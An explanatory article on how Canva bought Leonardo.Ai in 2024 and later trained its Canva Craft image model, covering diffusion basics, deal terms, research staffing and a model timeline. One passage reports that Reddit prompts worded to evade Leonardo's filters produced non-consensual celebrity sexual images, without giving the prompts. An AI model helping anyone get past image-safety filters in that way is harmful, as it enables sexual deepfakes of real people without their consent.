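# Leonardo.Ai and the making of Canva Craft: how Canva came to train its own image model

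## Canva, Leonardo.Ai and the 2024 acquisition

Canva is an Australian design company. Its website, which opened in 2013, lets people with no design training make posters, slides, menus and social media posts from templates, and about 250 million people use it each month. On 22 October 2026 the company announced Canva Craft, a model that produces images from written descriptions. According to Europa Press' *Canva introduce su propio modelo de generación de imágenes* (2026), Canva called Craft its first foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses) and said its own lab, Canva Research, had built and trained it from scratch.

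Canva bought Leonardo.Ai, a Sydney startup with its own image model, in 2024. In *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다*, an article for the Korean news site Wikitree, 송태섭 (2026) relayed a report in The AI Insider that Leonardo researchers helped develop Craft. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) went further, describing Craft as joint work by Canva's researchers and a Leonardo team. How much did Leonardo contribute, and why did Canva, which already owned a maker of image models, want to train another model under its own name?

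When Canva announced its purchase of Leonardo.Ai in 2024, it described Leonardo's Phoenix as a foundation model too. Craft is therefore Canva's first foundation model only if Phoenix and its successors count as Leonardo's work rather than Canva's.

### How a text-to-image model works

A text-to-image model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a new network the weights are random and the output is meaningless. Pre-training gives them useful values. Engineers gather an enormous set of captioned pictures, run the network over them many times, and adjust the weights after each batch to reduce the error. This can take weeks or months on a large stock of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The company pays for nearly all of this, including the failed runs, before it has a product to sell.

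Many of the best-known image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. The training task is short enough to write down. Take a picture x₀ with its caption c, draw some random noise ε, and mix the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is the noise level, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean picture) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as t rises. The network receives the noisy picture x_t, the level t and the caption c, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². A network that can estimate the noise at every level can run the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and a user's prompt, estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, often twenty to fifty times, until a picture remains.

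Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Each step is a full pass through the network, so the computation for one image is roughly the number of steps times the computation for one pass. Many systems double that by running the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and using the difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion reduces the computation by working on a compressed version of the picture, which for an image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 48 times fewer numbers than the full one. Distillation, which trains a faster model or one that needs fewer steps to reproduce a slower model's output, can cut the steps to a handful. Unlike the training bill, the inference bill recurs with every image requested, which matters a great deal to a company of Canva's size.

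Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it needs a tiny fraction of the data and computing that pre-training does. Leonardo sold fine-tuning as a product. According to Goldman's (2024) Fortune newsletter, *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn*, one of the startup's main features let customers train small models on, for example, a set of photographs, so that the same character would appear across images.

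### Renting, adapting, buying and training

The quickest way for a company to add image generation to its product is to send each prompt to a supplier's model and pay for each image returned. The company needs no research staff or training budget, but the supplier sets the price and decides when to change or retire the model.

A company can also adapt a model with open weights. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in 2022, and anyone with suitable hardware could download, run and fine-tune them. A company that does this pays for its own inference and can shape the model to its taste, within the limits set by the original developer's pre-training.

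A company that buys the maker of a model gets the model's weights, training code and data (as far as the seller had rights to it), along with any staff who stay. Training from scratch means starting from random weights and paying for all of the pre-training, but it lets the company choose the data and the network's design.

Owning an image model can become cheaper than paying a supplier per image if a company generates enough images. If a supplier charges p per image, and an owned model costs F to obtain and c per image to run, then n images cost pn from the supplier and F + cn from the owned model. Owning is cheaper once n passes F/(p − c), provided that c is below p. For Canva, n is large. The company said people had used its AI tools more than 7 billion times by July 2024, though that figure covers text tools as well as image ones.

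Avoiding a supplier's price is a reason to own a model, but it doesn't by itself justify training one from scratch. A company can also avoid that price by adapting open weights or by buying a model's maker, as Canva did with Leonardo.Ai in 2024. Cost therefore explains Craft only if the models Canva already owned were too weak to replace the rented ones, too expensive to run, or badly suited to design work.

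If Craft was "trained from scratch", its training did not start from the weights of Phoenix or any other model. Leonardo could still have supplied training code, methods for cleaning and captioning data, or researchers who remembered which earlier experiments had failed. Images from an older model can also be used to train a new one without reusing the older model's weights. Canva's statement that its own lab built Craft and the press reports that Leonardo researchers helped can therefore both be right.

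### Canva's image tools before the deal

Canva was early with generative AI. It launched Magic Write, a text tool, in December 2022, which Goldman noted was only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 it gathered its AI tools into a suite, Magic Studio. Magic Media was the suite's collection of generators for images, illustrations and video.

Canva relied heavily on other companies' models. For video, it used technology from Runway, an American company that specialises in it, as heise online's *Design app* reported in the autumn of 2024. Techpoint Africa's *Canva acquires AI startup Leonardoai to supercharge its design tools* described an AI product for visuals in general, including presentation slides, that ran on open-source software and on models from OpenAI and Google. The article does not specify which supplier was behind each feature or when each one started, but it does establish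 that just before the deal Canva was renting some models and using open-source ones as well.

Canva's earlier acquisitions included the photo libraries Pexels and Pixabay in 2019 and, in 2021, Kaleido, whose software removes backgrounds from photographs. None of these gave it a general image generator to compete with Firefly, the family of models that its larger rival Adobe had trained. Canva's existing image AI also seems to have been weaker than Leonardo's. When Canva added Leonardo's technology to its product as Dream Lab in October 2024, heise online expected significantly more detail and higher resolution than the previous AI had produced.

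### Leonardo.Ai from game art to Phoenix

JJ Fiasson, Jachin Bhasme and Chris Gillis founded Leonardo in Sydney in late 2022. Fiasson, who had already founded three companies, ran Leonardo and was Canva's head of generative AI by the time Craft launched. The founders' first intended customers were people who make video games. *Leonardo AI*, the venture capital firm Blackbird's page on its investment, describes a platform on which users could build many assets in the same style, reuse them, and train their own image models. A game needs hundreds of swords, doors and potions that look as if they belong together, which may be why fine-tuning was so prominent in the product.

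The platform opened in December 2022. Within a year its users were generating 4.5 million images a day, according to Startup Daily's *Canva prompts takeover of hot generative AI startup Leonardo.AI* (2024), and it had one of the most popular channels on the chat service Discord. By July 2024 it had 19 million registered users, who had made more than a billion images in about 18 months. That averages about 1.8 million images a day, each with an inference cost for a startup of 120 employees.

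Leonardo launched on Stable Diffusion, as both Goldman and heise online reported, so it began by adapting open weights rather than training its own foundation model. *Canva buys local GenAI startup Leonardo.AI* identified Phoenix, released in June 2024, as the company's first foundation model. Canva's announcement credited Phoenix with following prompts unusually closely and with putting coherent, accurate text into images. This is the seller's description, repeated by the buyer, but the emphasis on text is notable because legible lettering matters much more in a poster than in a painting of a dragon.

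Phoenix was about a month old when the deal became public, so it had no long record as a product. But Leonardo's research team had just moved from adapting another company's model to releasing its own, and few Australian companies could offer Canva such a team. Capital Brief's *Canva to buy Leonardo.Ai en route to IPO* similarly described the deal at the time as a purchase of significant AI know-how as well as nearly 20 million users.

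Leonardo raised A$47 million, about US$31 million at the time, in a round announced in December 2023. The investors included Blackbird, Side Stage Ventures, Smash Capital, TIRTA Ventures, Gaorong Capital and Samsung Next. Startup Daily's *The price of AI* put the company's valuation in that round at about A$121 million. Goldman put the total raised at nearly US$39 million. Within months, Leonardo was seeking more funding.

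Earlier in 2024, Leonardo was discussing a Series B round, usually a startup's second large funding round, with venture capital firms, but it ended up selling to Canva instead, according to Capital Brief's *Leonardo.Ai begins a second life under Canva*. Fiasson's remarks to the same outlet that October suggest why a sale appealed. "Every researcher needs access to compute," Fiasson said, explaining that more of it lets a team run more experiments in parallel. Fiasson was part of Canva by then and had good reason to present the sale favorably, but the need for compute was real. A company that trains foundation models has to spend money on GPUs before it knows whether a model will be any good, and Canva had far more money than Leonardo did.

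### The terms and the promises

Canva announced its acquisition of Leonardo.Ai on 30 July 2024, Sydney time. The sale seems to have closed in August. Capital Brief dates it to that month, and on 15 August the law firm K&L Gates (2024), which had advised Leonardo, published a notice about its work on the sale.

Neither side disclosed the price. The usual estimate is more than A$320 million, reported by Bonyhady (2024) in the Australian Financial Review article *Canva’s AI prize Leonardo traded for $320m, dividing VC industry*. Startup Daily explained where the figure came from, and it is less certain than its wide use suggests. Documents from Blackbird valued its stake in Leonardo.Ai at A$29.7 million in June 2024, which implies a total of A$320 million only if the stake was a little over 9%. Earlier reports had put the stake at 20%, which would imply a total of about A$150 million. Another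 report said Blackbird valued its stake at A$60 million, which at 20% would imply A$300 million. The best support for the A$320 million figure is a Blackbird spokesperson's confirmation to the Australian Financial Review that the sale price exceeded it. If so, Canva paid more than two and a half times Leonardo.Ai's valuation seven months earlier.

Canva paid in a mix of cash and stock, according to RTTNews' *Canva Acquires AI Startup Leonardo.AI*. Startup Daily, citing Capital Brief's sources, added that the investors chose Canva shares while the founders also took some cash. Bonyhady found some people in the venture capital industry deriding the deal as a rescue, or "saviour" purchase, and others calling it a smart defensive move. They could both be right if Leonardo was short of money for computing while Canva lacked a good image model.

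All 120 Leonardo employees, including executives, were to join Canva. Canva promised to keep investing in Leonardo's standalone platform while integrating its technology throughout Magic Studio. PetaPixel's *Canva Acquires Generative AI Platform Leonardo, Continuing its Expansion* (2024), citing The Verge, reported that the integration would be rapid and include Magic Media. TechRadar's *Canva continues spending spree* quoted Canva's assurance that Leonardo would "continue to operate independently" and keep doing its own model research.

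The part of the deal most relevant to Craft was an exception to Leonardo's independence. Fiasson told the business publication SmartCompany that the two companies' teams would work together on AI, "particularly around foundational model development", and on research across both platforms. Joint work on foundation models was therefore part of the plan from the first week. A Canva model developed with Leonardo researchers would fit that plan, and it would be hard to separate the two companies' contributions afterwards.

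Tech Monitor reported that Canva said it would not share users' content with Leonardo unless they opted in. The promise applied to what customers make and upload, not to the professionally made templates in Canva's own library, millions of which Canva later used to train Craft.

### Deepfakes and training data

In March 2024, four months before Canva acquired Leonardo, the technology site 404 Media reported that its reporter Emanuel Maiberg had used prompts from Reddit to produce sexual images of celebrities with Leonardo, without their consent. Maiberg had also found a Telegram group that traded such images, and the person who made some of them credited Leonardo. The AI Incident Database's *Leonardo AI users* dates the incident to 26 March.

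Leonardo's filters blocked crude prompts that had worked on Civitai, a rival image site, and returned a moderation error, according to Startup Daily's *Generative AI startup Leonardo is being used to make deepfake celebrity porn* (2024). The Reddit prompts didn't trigger the filters because of how they were worded. A company spokesperson responded that Leonardo combined several layers of automated filtering with manual moderation, had already changed many of the mechanisms people had exploited, and would make more changes within weeks.

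Fortune raised the matter again on the day of the deal. Cameron Adams, a co-founder of Canva, told Goldman that Leonardo had "done a ton of work to tighten up their systems". Goldman thought this was probably true, and pointed to Reddit users who were now complaining that the filters blocked harmless phrases. A well-known hacker called Pliny the Prompter told Fortune that if Phoenix was anything like other image models, it would not be hard to get deepfakes out of it. This was a guess based on experience with other systems, not a test of Phoenix. Phoenix did not exist when 404 Media ran its story, so the episode is evidence mainly about Leonardo's filters in early 2024.

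The doubts about training data have more to do with Canva's later choices. When TechCrunch asked what its models had trained on, Leonardo answered "licensed, synthetic, and publicly available/open source data", according to a copy of The Verge's report on the site techyes. PetaPixel called the answer vague, and TechRadar noted that the data behind Phoenix remained elusive. Adams gave Goldman a similar answer, citing "publicly available" data and open data from Creative Commons, a licensing scheme through which people let others reuse their work. Neither answer rules out copyrighted material. A copyrighted photograph on a public web page is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense, and Goldman observed that there was no proof that Phoenix's data excluded such material. "Synthetic" is also unclear, because synthetic images usually come from other models with their own training data. Leonardo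 had launched using a model from Stability AI, which was already facing several copyright suits.

Canva had long offered its business customers indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal costs, although its terms of service made customers liable for problems with the images themselves. An indemnity moves risk from the customer to Canva, which gives Canva good reason to want to know what is in a model's training set. With Phoenix, Canva was relying on decisions Leonardo had made about training data before the purchase. Training a model from scratch would let Canva make those decisions itself, though no report on the 2024 deal mentions a plan to train one for that reason.

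## What statements and staffing show about who built Craft

### The launch reports

Canva credits Craft to Canva Research alone. Its launch post, according to 송태섭, described Craft as the first frontier model made specifically for design. Canva also said that Craft's results on DesignArena, a public site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of outputs, had made Canva Research the second-ranked lab in the world for image generation.

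The claim that Leonardo researchers took part comes from the press. 송태섭 drew on Canva's post, Startup Daily, Open Magazine and The AI Insider, but credited this detail only to The AI Insider. posttoday made the stronger claim of joint work but gave no source.

One of these two reports probably drew on the other, or both drew on an earlier article. posttoday wrote that outside analysts thought Canva's value had fallen from US$42 billion to about US$35 billion, and 송태섭 found the same figures, also credited to analysts, in The AI Insider. Startup Daily gave different figures, US$38.9 billion and US$31 billion. If the two reports are connected, posttoday's stronger wording may come from translation, since an English phrase such as "worked with researchers from Leonardo" could easily turn into either version.

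How reliable the claim is then depends on its source. If Canva told a journalist that Leonardo researchers had worked on Craft, the claim is almost certainly true, because Canva knows who worked on its own model. But a journalist may have just assumed this because Canva bought Leonardo, an image-model company, in 2024, in which case the claim adds no evidence beyond the acquisition itself. Neither article includes details that would distinguish these cases, such as a researcher's name or the number of people involved.

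Neither article connects Leonardo with a particular part of Craft, which consists of a planning model that decides the layout and a second model that draws the picture. Leonardo's researchers would most obviously have been useful on the drawing model, which is closer to their earlier work on Phoenix, but this is a guess based on their experience.

### Fiasson's move from Leonardo to Canva

JJ Fiasson's career is better evidence than either report. He co-founded Leonardo and ran it until the sale, and by the time Craft came out he was Canva's head of generative AI.

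The launch coverage does not date Fiasson's appointment as head of generative AI, which could have come at any time in the 26 months between the sale and the launch. The date matters because someone who started in late 2024 would probably have had a say in whether to train Craft, whom to hire for it and which designs to try, while someone who started in the summer of 2026 would have taken over a project that other people had planned.

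According to 송태섭, Fiasson said at the launch that Craft does excellent work when the layout and lettering have to be perfect, and that it also renders people and landscapes remarkably well. In the quoted remark, Fiasson does not mention Leonardo or who built Craft.

Canva had another possible spokesperson in Danny Wu, its head of AI products, who explained the Canva Design Model to the press when it launched in October 2025. That model produces editable layered designs rather than flat images. In The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* (2025), Wu argued that a presentation or a website is too substantial to get from one prompt, because people want to adjust it and add to it afterwards. He focused on what customers do with a design, which fits his product role. Canva's choice of Fiasson to speak for the image model a year later suggests that Fiasson was responsible for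 image generation, although companies also choose spokespeople for how well they are known or how well they speak.

Even a clear line of responsibility would show only who directed the work. The coverage presents Fiasson as a founder and executive, and someone in that position can decide what a lab works on without writing any of the training code. The coverage doesn't identify the researchers who wrote that code, and neither launch article names Fiasson's two co-founders or any other former Leonardo employee.

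Researchers' need for computing power, which Fiasson stressed in October 2024, also makes it harder to assign credit. As a startup, Leonardo had to raise money for its experiments, and after the sale Canva could pay for them. If a former Leonardo researcher found a better training method in 2025, that might have been possible only because Canva had paid for twenty failed attempts first. One could reasonably credit such a result to either company.

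### How separate Leonardo stayed

Canva seems to have kept its promise that Leonardo would stay independent, at least in what customers see. 송태섭, relaying Startup Daily, described a "seat cycling" fraud in 2026, in which people exploited the link between Canva and Leonardo accounts to collect free AI tokens, the credits that pay for generating images, and then resold them. The fraud was possible only because Leonardo still had its own accounts and tokens and Canva had connected them to its system.

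Cameron Adams, the Canva co-founder, likewise listed Leonardo beside OpenAI in an interview with OpenAI about the companies Canva works with. OpenAI is an outside supplier, so Adams was describing Leonardo as something other than an ordinary Canva department. But people often use a subsidiary's brand name long after its staff have joined the parent company's teams, and a company can keep a website running under an old name while its researchers work on something else.

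Leonardo released an image model called Lucid Origin in August 2025, and by April 2026 Capital Brief was listing "Canva Lucid Origin" among Canva's proprietary models. Canva had already put its own name on a model that came from Leonardo, so it could do the same with work that Leonardo researchers did inside a Canva lab. The absence of Leonardo's name from Craft is therefore only weak evidence that Leonardo's people didn't work on it.

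### From Leonardo's staff to CORE

At an event in Los Angeles in April 2026, Canva launched Canva AI 2.0, an assistant that uses Canva's tools to turn a goal, sketch or brief into finished designs. It also publicized its research unit, Canva Original Research and Exploration, or CORE. Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0* reported that the unit had more than 100 researchers working to create foundation models for design. Capital Brief put it at more than 120 people. The two figures are compatible, and the larger one may include managers and engineers whom Canva doesn't count as researchers.

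Capital Brief also made the strongest statement on record about Leonardo's role, reporting that the 2024 acquisition "seeded" this research division. If so, CORE grew out of Leonardo's team, and anything it built, presumably including Craft, can be traced to the acquisition. Constellation Research drew a looser connection, writing that Canva had bought Leonardo for its image models and that the investment had resulted in a major reinvention of the platform. That could be true whether Leonardo's researchers were central to the new lab or only a small part of it.

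CORE's 120 people cannot be the same group as the 120 employees who joined Canva from Leonardo in 2024. Those employees were Leonardo's whole staff, and some of them must have handled customer support, moderation, marketing and ordinary software engineering for its large website. Canva kept that website open, so it still needed people to do those jobs. Nobody has published how many of the 120 worked on models. If, for illustration, 40 did and all of them stayed, they would make up a third of CORE in 2026. Any plausible number leaves room for many people who were already at Canva or whom Canva hired later.

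"Seeded" is consistent with this because it describes how the division began, and a team that supplied a lab's first members can be a minority of it two years later. Early members do tend to have disproportionate influence, because they choose the tools, write the first training code and interview later candidates. Leonardo's share of CORE's methods could therefore be larger than its share of the staff.

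The division's timetable also points to Leonardo. According to Capital Brief, the division's first generation of models took more than two years to develop, but only about 20 months passed between the closing of the sale and April 2026. If that figure is right, work on those models began before Canva owned Leonardo, either at Leonardo or in a separate group at Canva. The image models probably started at Leonardo, which was training Phoenix in that period while Canva still relied on suppliers and open-source software for much of its AI.

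In the same article, Capital Brief also wrote that the acquisition had made it possible to rebuild Canva's whole product, with engineers converting every feature into a call that an AI agent can make. Cliff Obrecht, Canva's co-founder and chief operating officer, told the outlet that the company had to teach the agent which feature to call and when. The claim about the acquisition is harder to accept, because this work is mostly software engineering and training language models to use tools, and experience with image generators helps with little of it. The acquisition may have brought in people and confidence that helped the wider project, but Canva also had an obvious interest in presenting an expensive purchase as the foundation of its new product, and the article seems to draw on Canva's own account.

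It is also unclear how CORE relates to Canva Research, the lab that Canva credited six months later. The simplest explanation is that they are the same unit, since "Canva Research" is a natural shortening of CORE's full name and both names refer to an in-house lab that trains foundation models. Canva Research could also be a broader name that covers CORE and other groups. No announcement of a renaming or merger connects them. If they are the same, Leonardo seeded the lab that built Craft, and Canva's statement about who built the model includes Leonardo's former staff without mentioning them.

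### The case for a wider lab

Fortune (2026) wrote that Canva's acquisitions of several AI startups, including Leonardo, had helped it produce its own foundation models. Of the three startups Fortune mentioned, only Leonardo could plausibly have contributed to the models Canva had by then. The other two, Simtheory, which makes a platform for building agents, and Ortto, a marketing automation company, had joined Canva only the week before, and neither specialised in images. Kaleido, which makes background-removal software, is a better candidate for a second source of image expertise, though no report connects it with Craft.

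The Canva Design Model further supports the wider reading. The Letter Two reported in October 2025 that Canva had built it from the ground up as a foundation model, a year before Canva described Craft in much the same language. By April 2026 it was part of the main product. Canva's release, reprinted in Agile Brand Guide's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*, said the model keeps everything the assistant makes in layers, so that a user can swap a picture or change a headline without disturbing the rest. Such a model has to represent text boxes, spacing and the order of layers, unlike the game art that Leonardo started with. Canva had evidently assembled people who could work on the structure of a design as well as on pictures, and Craft's planning model decides the structure of a picture.

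The weakness of this argument is that nobody has shown that a separate group built the Design Model. The 2024 plan was for Leonardo's and Canva's teams to develop foundation models together, and the Design Model appeared more than a year into that arrangement, so Leonardo researchers may have worked on it too.

Some of what went into Craft, however, clearly came from outside Leonardo. Canva trained the model on templates from its own content library, and professional designers gave feedback on its output. 송태섭 also reported that designers worked alongside researchers to compare Craft's images with those of leading rivals. Even if former Leonardo employees had written all the training code, the choice of data and much of the judgment about good design would still have come from Canva's side, and these are a substantial part of the work on a model whose main selling point is layout.

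The speed of CORE's work also suggests, though less strongly, that the wider lab built Craft. Capital Brief reported that by April 2026 the division could train, evaluate and deploy a new model in as little as a month. Craft came out six months later. Canva has not said when work on Craft began, so most of it could have happened after CORE had grown past 100 people. But a month is very little time to train a large image model from scratch, and the models CORE finished fastest may well have been fine-tuned or distilled versions of existing ones. If Craft took a year or more, work on it began when the lab was younger and probably smaller, and Leonardo's original researchers would have made up a larger share of the staff.

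The evidence suggests that Canva's image research began with Leonardo's team and that the lab around that team had grown considerably by the time Craft appeared. Capital Brief's account of how CORE started and Fiasson's position both support the claim about the team's founding role. The size of CORE, the Design Model and the use of Canva's own templates support the claim about the lab's growth. This evidence is not enough to estimate what percentage of the work on Craft came from Leonardo's team.

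### Documents that could divide the credit

The launch coverage of Craft cites no technical report or author list, and bases its description of how the model was built on Canva's announcement. AI labs often publish a technical report with a major model, and its author list may separate project leads from people who worked on data, training code or evaluation. Comparing such a list for Craft with Leonardo's staff in July 2024 would show how many of the builders came through the acquisition and what they did.

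The coverage mentions no patent either, but this is less informative because patent offices usually publish applications, which name the inventors, about 18 months after the first filing. If Canva applied for a patent on Craft's two-stage design shortly before the launch, the application would normally become public in the first half of 2028.

Canva's current staff will also become a poorer guide to who built the model. On 4 November 2026, 13 days after the launch, the company announced a restructure affecting more than 1,200 people, or 22% of its workforce, according to Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026). Those figures imply a workforce of roughly 5,500, of which a lab the size of CORE would be about 2%. Canva would not say how many of the 1,200 would lose their jobs. It is asking some of them to change roles or move to central offices,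 with Sydney as the main base for more of its product teams and specialists.

Melanie Perkins, Canva's chief executive, told staff that the company was reducing narrow specialisation and combining overlapping responsibilities. If Leonardo and Canva still had separate image-research teams, they would be obvious candidates for combining. Information Age reported no effect on Leonardo or the research lab, so there is no sign yet that the cuts reached the people who made Craft.

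## The image models Canva used from 2024 to 2026

Canva's customers were making images with AI inside the product well before Craft, first with a generator that ran on Stable Diffusion and then with Leonardo's Phoenix. Canva also kept using outside companies' models. In April 2026 it announced an image generator under its own name, six months before Craft, which it called its first.

| Date | Model | Who trained it | Name it carried | What it produced | Where Canva used it |
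|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | Generator using Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners (base model) | Canva | Flat images | Canva's editor |
| By October 2024 | Runway's video technology | Runway | Runway | Video | Magic Media |
| October 2024 | Phoenix | Leonardo | Leonardo | Flat images | Dream Lab |
| August 2025 | Lucid Origin | Leonardo | Leonardo | Flat images, up to Full HD | Leonardo's own platform at first |
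| October 2025 | Canva Design Model | Canva | Canva | Editable layered designs | Canva's design tools |
| April 2026 | Canva Proteus | Canva's CORE unit; Leonardo's share unknown | Canva | Existing images in a new style | Announced with Canva AI 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Canva Lucid Origin | Leonardo, if this is the 2025 model | Canva | Flat images | Announced with Canva AI 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Canva I2V | Canva's CORE unit; Leonardo's share unknown | Canva | Video from a still image | Announced with Canva AI 2.0 |
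| Various | Models from OpenAI and Google | Those companies | Varied | Images and other output | Various AI features |
| October 2026 | Canva Craft | Canva Research | Canva | Flat images with a planned layout | Dream Lab and a public API |

### Phoenix in Dream Lab

Canva launched Dream Lab in October 2024, two months after the sale closed. Capital Brief called it the first tool Leonardo had built for Canva and likened it to the image generators Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E. The article also described Phoenix as the first foundation model built by an Australian company. Leonardo had finished Phoenix before the sale, so the work in those two months was mostly connecting it to Canva's product.

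Users typed a description and picked a style. According to TechRadar's *Canva unveils new image generator powered by Leonardo.ai*, Canva said the tool could make up to 15 types of graphic, including 3D renders and illustrations, and could use a reference image as a guide. It could also make photorealistic portraits and pictures with several subjects.

Dream Lab gave free users 20 prompts a month and paying customers 500. heise online worked out that every image had roughly 1.25 million pixels whatever its shape, with squares at 1120 by 1120 and widescreen images at 1472 by 832. Phoenix 1.0 can generate images of up to 5 megapixels, four times Dream Lab's size, according to the *leonardoai/phoenix-1.0* listing on Replicate, a site where developers pay to run models. Canva may have kept the images small to save computing power, or it may have launched Dream Lab on an earlier version of Phoenix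 with a lower limit.

Canva already had image generators when it launched Dream Lab. *Canva has a shiny new text-to-image generator*, a news article from the week of the launch, reported that Canva had its own generator using Stable Diffusion and hosted several apps from other companies. Canva was also open about where the new model came from.

### What Leonardo disclosed about Phoenix and Lucid Origin

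In August 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began running both of Leonardo's main image models for outside developers. Cloudflare's *State-of-the-art image generation Leonardo models* (2025) stated that Leonardo had trained Phoenix "from the ground up", and Replicate uses nearly the same phrase. Both descriptions probably come from Leonardo's own marketing, so they count as one source. But Leonardo knew how it had trained Phoenix, and if it was telling the truth, Canva had owned an image model trained from scratch since its purchase of Leonardo closed.

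Leonardo disclosed much less about how Phoenix works. Cloudflare described both models as closed-source, and neither its post nor the Replicate listing gives a number of weights, a training set or a network design. The settings that developers can change offer some clues. Cloudflare's sample request for Phoenix asks for 25 steps and includes a random seed, a guidance value and a negative prompt, which is a description of what the picture should not look like. Diffusion models normally have exactly these controls. Guidance combines the network's estimates with and without the prompt, and the standard formula is

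ε̃ = ε̂(x_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε̂(x_t, t, c) − ε̂(x_t, t, ∅)]

where c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and w is the guidance value. At w = 1 the formula returns the network's ordinary estimate of the noise. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, often at some cost to variety. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one, which pushes the picture away from whatever it describes. Cloudflare's *phoenix-1.0*, the technical listing, allows guidance from 2 to 10 and sets it at 2 by default.

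So Phoenix is very likely a diffusion model or a close relative, such as a flow matching model. Flow matching trains the network to estimate the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. Both methods have the same controls, so Phoenix's settings don't show which one it uses.

Leonardo said more about what Phoenix could do. *Leonardo Phoenix Model*, a page by Marc S on the company's help site, says that the model could write whole sentences in an image and that users could revise a picture with short everyday phrases through a feature called Edit with AI.

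Lucid Origin followed in August 2025, a year after the sale. *Lucid Origin*, a Leonardo help page by Susan Bhasme, credited the model to researchers with backgrounds in machine learning and the visual arts, who had trained it to produce Full HD images. Leonardo advertised brighter colors, more varied people and a wider range of styles. It also promised clean text and sharp layouts for branded and promotional content. That is closer to Canva's business than game art is, though Phoenix had been good at lettering before the sale, and nearly every image lab was working on the problem by the time Lucid Origin came out.

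Leonardo advised customers using the API (the interface through which other software calls a model) to generate images of 1440 by 1440 pixels in no more than 15 steps. An image of that size has as many pixels as a Full HD frame, and about two-thirds more than Dream Lab's images had in 2024. Cloudflare measured 4.38 seconds for a smaller Lucid Origin image at 25 steps, against 4.89 seconds for Phoenix, but it reported only one timing for each model, so the difference may mean little. If the time scales with the number of steps, the smaller Lucid Origin image would take about 2.6 seconds at 15 steps.

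WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to Lucid Origin, wrote that the model had debuted in sixth place on the image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. WaveSpeedAI also said its quality was similar to that of FLUX.1 Kontext, from the German company Black Forest Labs. A reseller has an incentive to pick a flattering figure, but sixth place would still be a strong result for a lab of Leonardo's size.

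It is less clear whether Leonardo trained Lucid Origin from scratch. Cloudflare said that Phoenix was trained from scratch but, a few lines later, called Lucid Origin only a recent addition to Leonardo's family of models. Bhasme wrote that Leonardo had built Lucid Origin, which would also be true if Leonardo had fine-tuned an existing model. Leonardo also designed a related model, Lucid Realism, to make starting frames for video, and it had "some similarities" with Lucid Origin. Models in a family often share one round of pre-training and differ only in their later training. Lucid Origin could be a new model, or it could have started from the weights of Phoenix or Lucid Realism.

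At this point the models were still publicly presented as Leonardo's. Cloudflare's post introduced Leonardo as a lab that trains its own models, quoted its chief technology officer, Peter Runham, and did not mention Canva. Runham suggested using the models for game characters and personalized website images.

### The Canva Design Model

Canva's next model, the Canva Design Model of October 2025, generated designs whose parts users could edit separately. If a user asked Phoenix for a poster for a bake sale on Saturday, it would return a grid of pixels, about 3.8 million numbers at Dream Lab's square size, with nothing marking the word "Saturday" as text. To change the day to Sunday, someone would have to repaint that part of the picture or generate it again. The Canva Design Model would return something more like a list of parts, such as a text box (with its words, font, size and position),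 a photograph, and a colored shape behind them both, so the user could click on "Saturday" and type "Sunday".

Danny Wu of Canva drew this contrast when speaking to The Letter Two. Canva said it had trained the Design Model to "understand the complexity of design", but it still needed an image generator to make the pictures that go in a poster's layers.

Some analysts have confused Phoenix with Canva's Design Model. *Canva's Three-Layer AI Stack*, a note from the private-company research firm Sacra, describes Phoenix as handling "design structure" in Canva's product, although the Design Model does that. Phoenix can place a headline sensibly within a picture, but its output is still pixels.

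Mistaking Phoenix for Canva's layout model would make the stage in which Craft plans a layout before drawing look like a continuation of Leonardo's earliest research. Phoenix and Lucid Origin are more likely ancestors of the part of Craft that draws, while the Design Model is the more natural precedent for the part that plans. This is a guess based on what the models do, since Canva has not said that Craft reuses anything from the Design Model.

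### Proteus, Lucid Origin and I2V under Canva's name

In April 2026 Canva announced three models alongside Canva AI 2.0. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed them as Canva Proteus for style transfer (redrawing an existing picture in another style), Canva Lucid Origin for generating images, and Canva I2V for turning a still image into video.

Canva claimed that its models were up to 7 times faster and 30 times cheaper than comparable frontier models, but the two figures come from different models. In Canva's release, as TechIntelPro published it, I2V was 7 times faster and 17 times cheaper, Lucid Origin was 5 times faster and 30 times cheaper, and Proteus was 2 times faster and 23 times cheaper. Canva did not name the rival models or give any measure of quality with these figures.

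Canva Lucid Origin has the same name and function as the model Leonardo had released eight months earlier, so the two are very likely related. Canva may have only relabelled Leonardo's model, or it may have changed the model first, for example by distilling it into a version that needs fewer steps. Distillation could account for some of Canva Lucid Origin's speed.

The origins of the other two, I2V and Proteus, are harder to trace. Canva presented all three models as the work of its research unit, CORE, without saying who had trained each one. I2V would fit with Leonardo's earlier work, because Leonardo's platform already let users animate Lucid Origin images, and Lucid Realism existed mainly to supply images for animation. But Leonardo didn't name the animation model on its help page. Proteus does style transfer, which is too common a feature to indicate who made the model.

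### The outside models

Canva also used models it didn't own throughout this period. In 2024 it relied on Runway for video. Canva later had its own video model, I2V, at least for users who start from a still picture. It is unknown whether I2V replaced Runway's technology fully or only partly.

OpenAI and Google had supplied Canva before the acquisition, and Cameron Adams later named OpenAI as one of the companies Canva works with. When Craft launched, posttoday reported that Canva had until then depended on several outside providers for image generation, but it did not name them or say which features they served.

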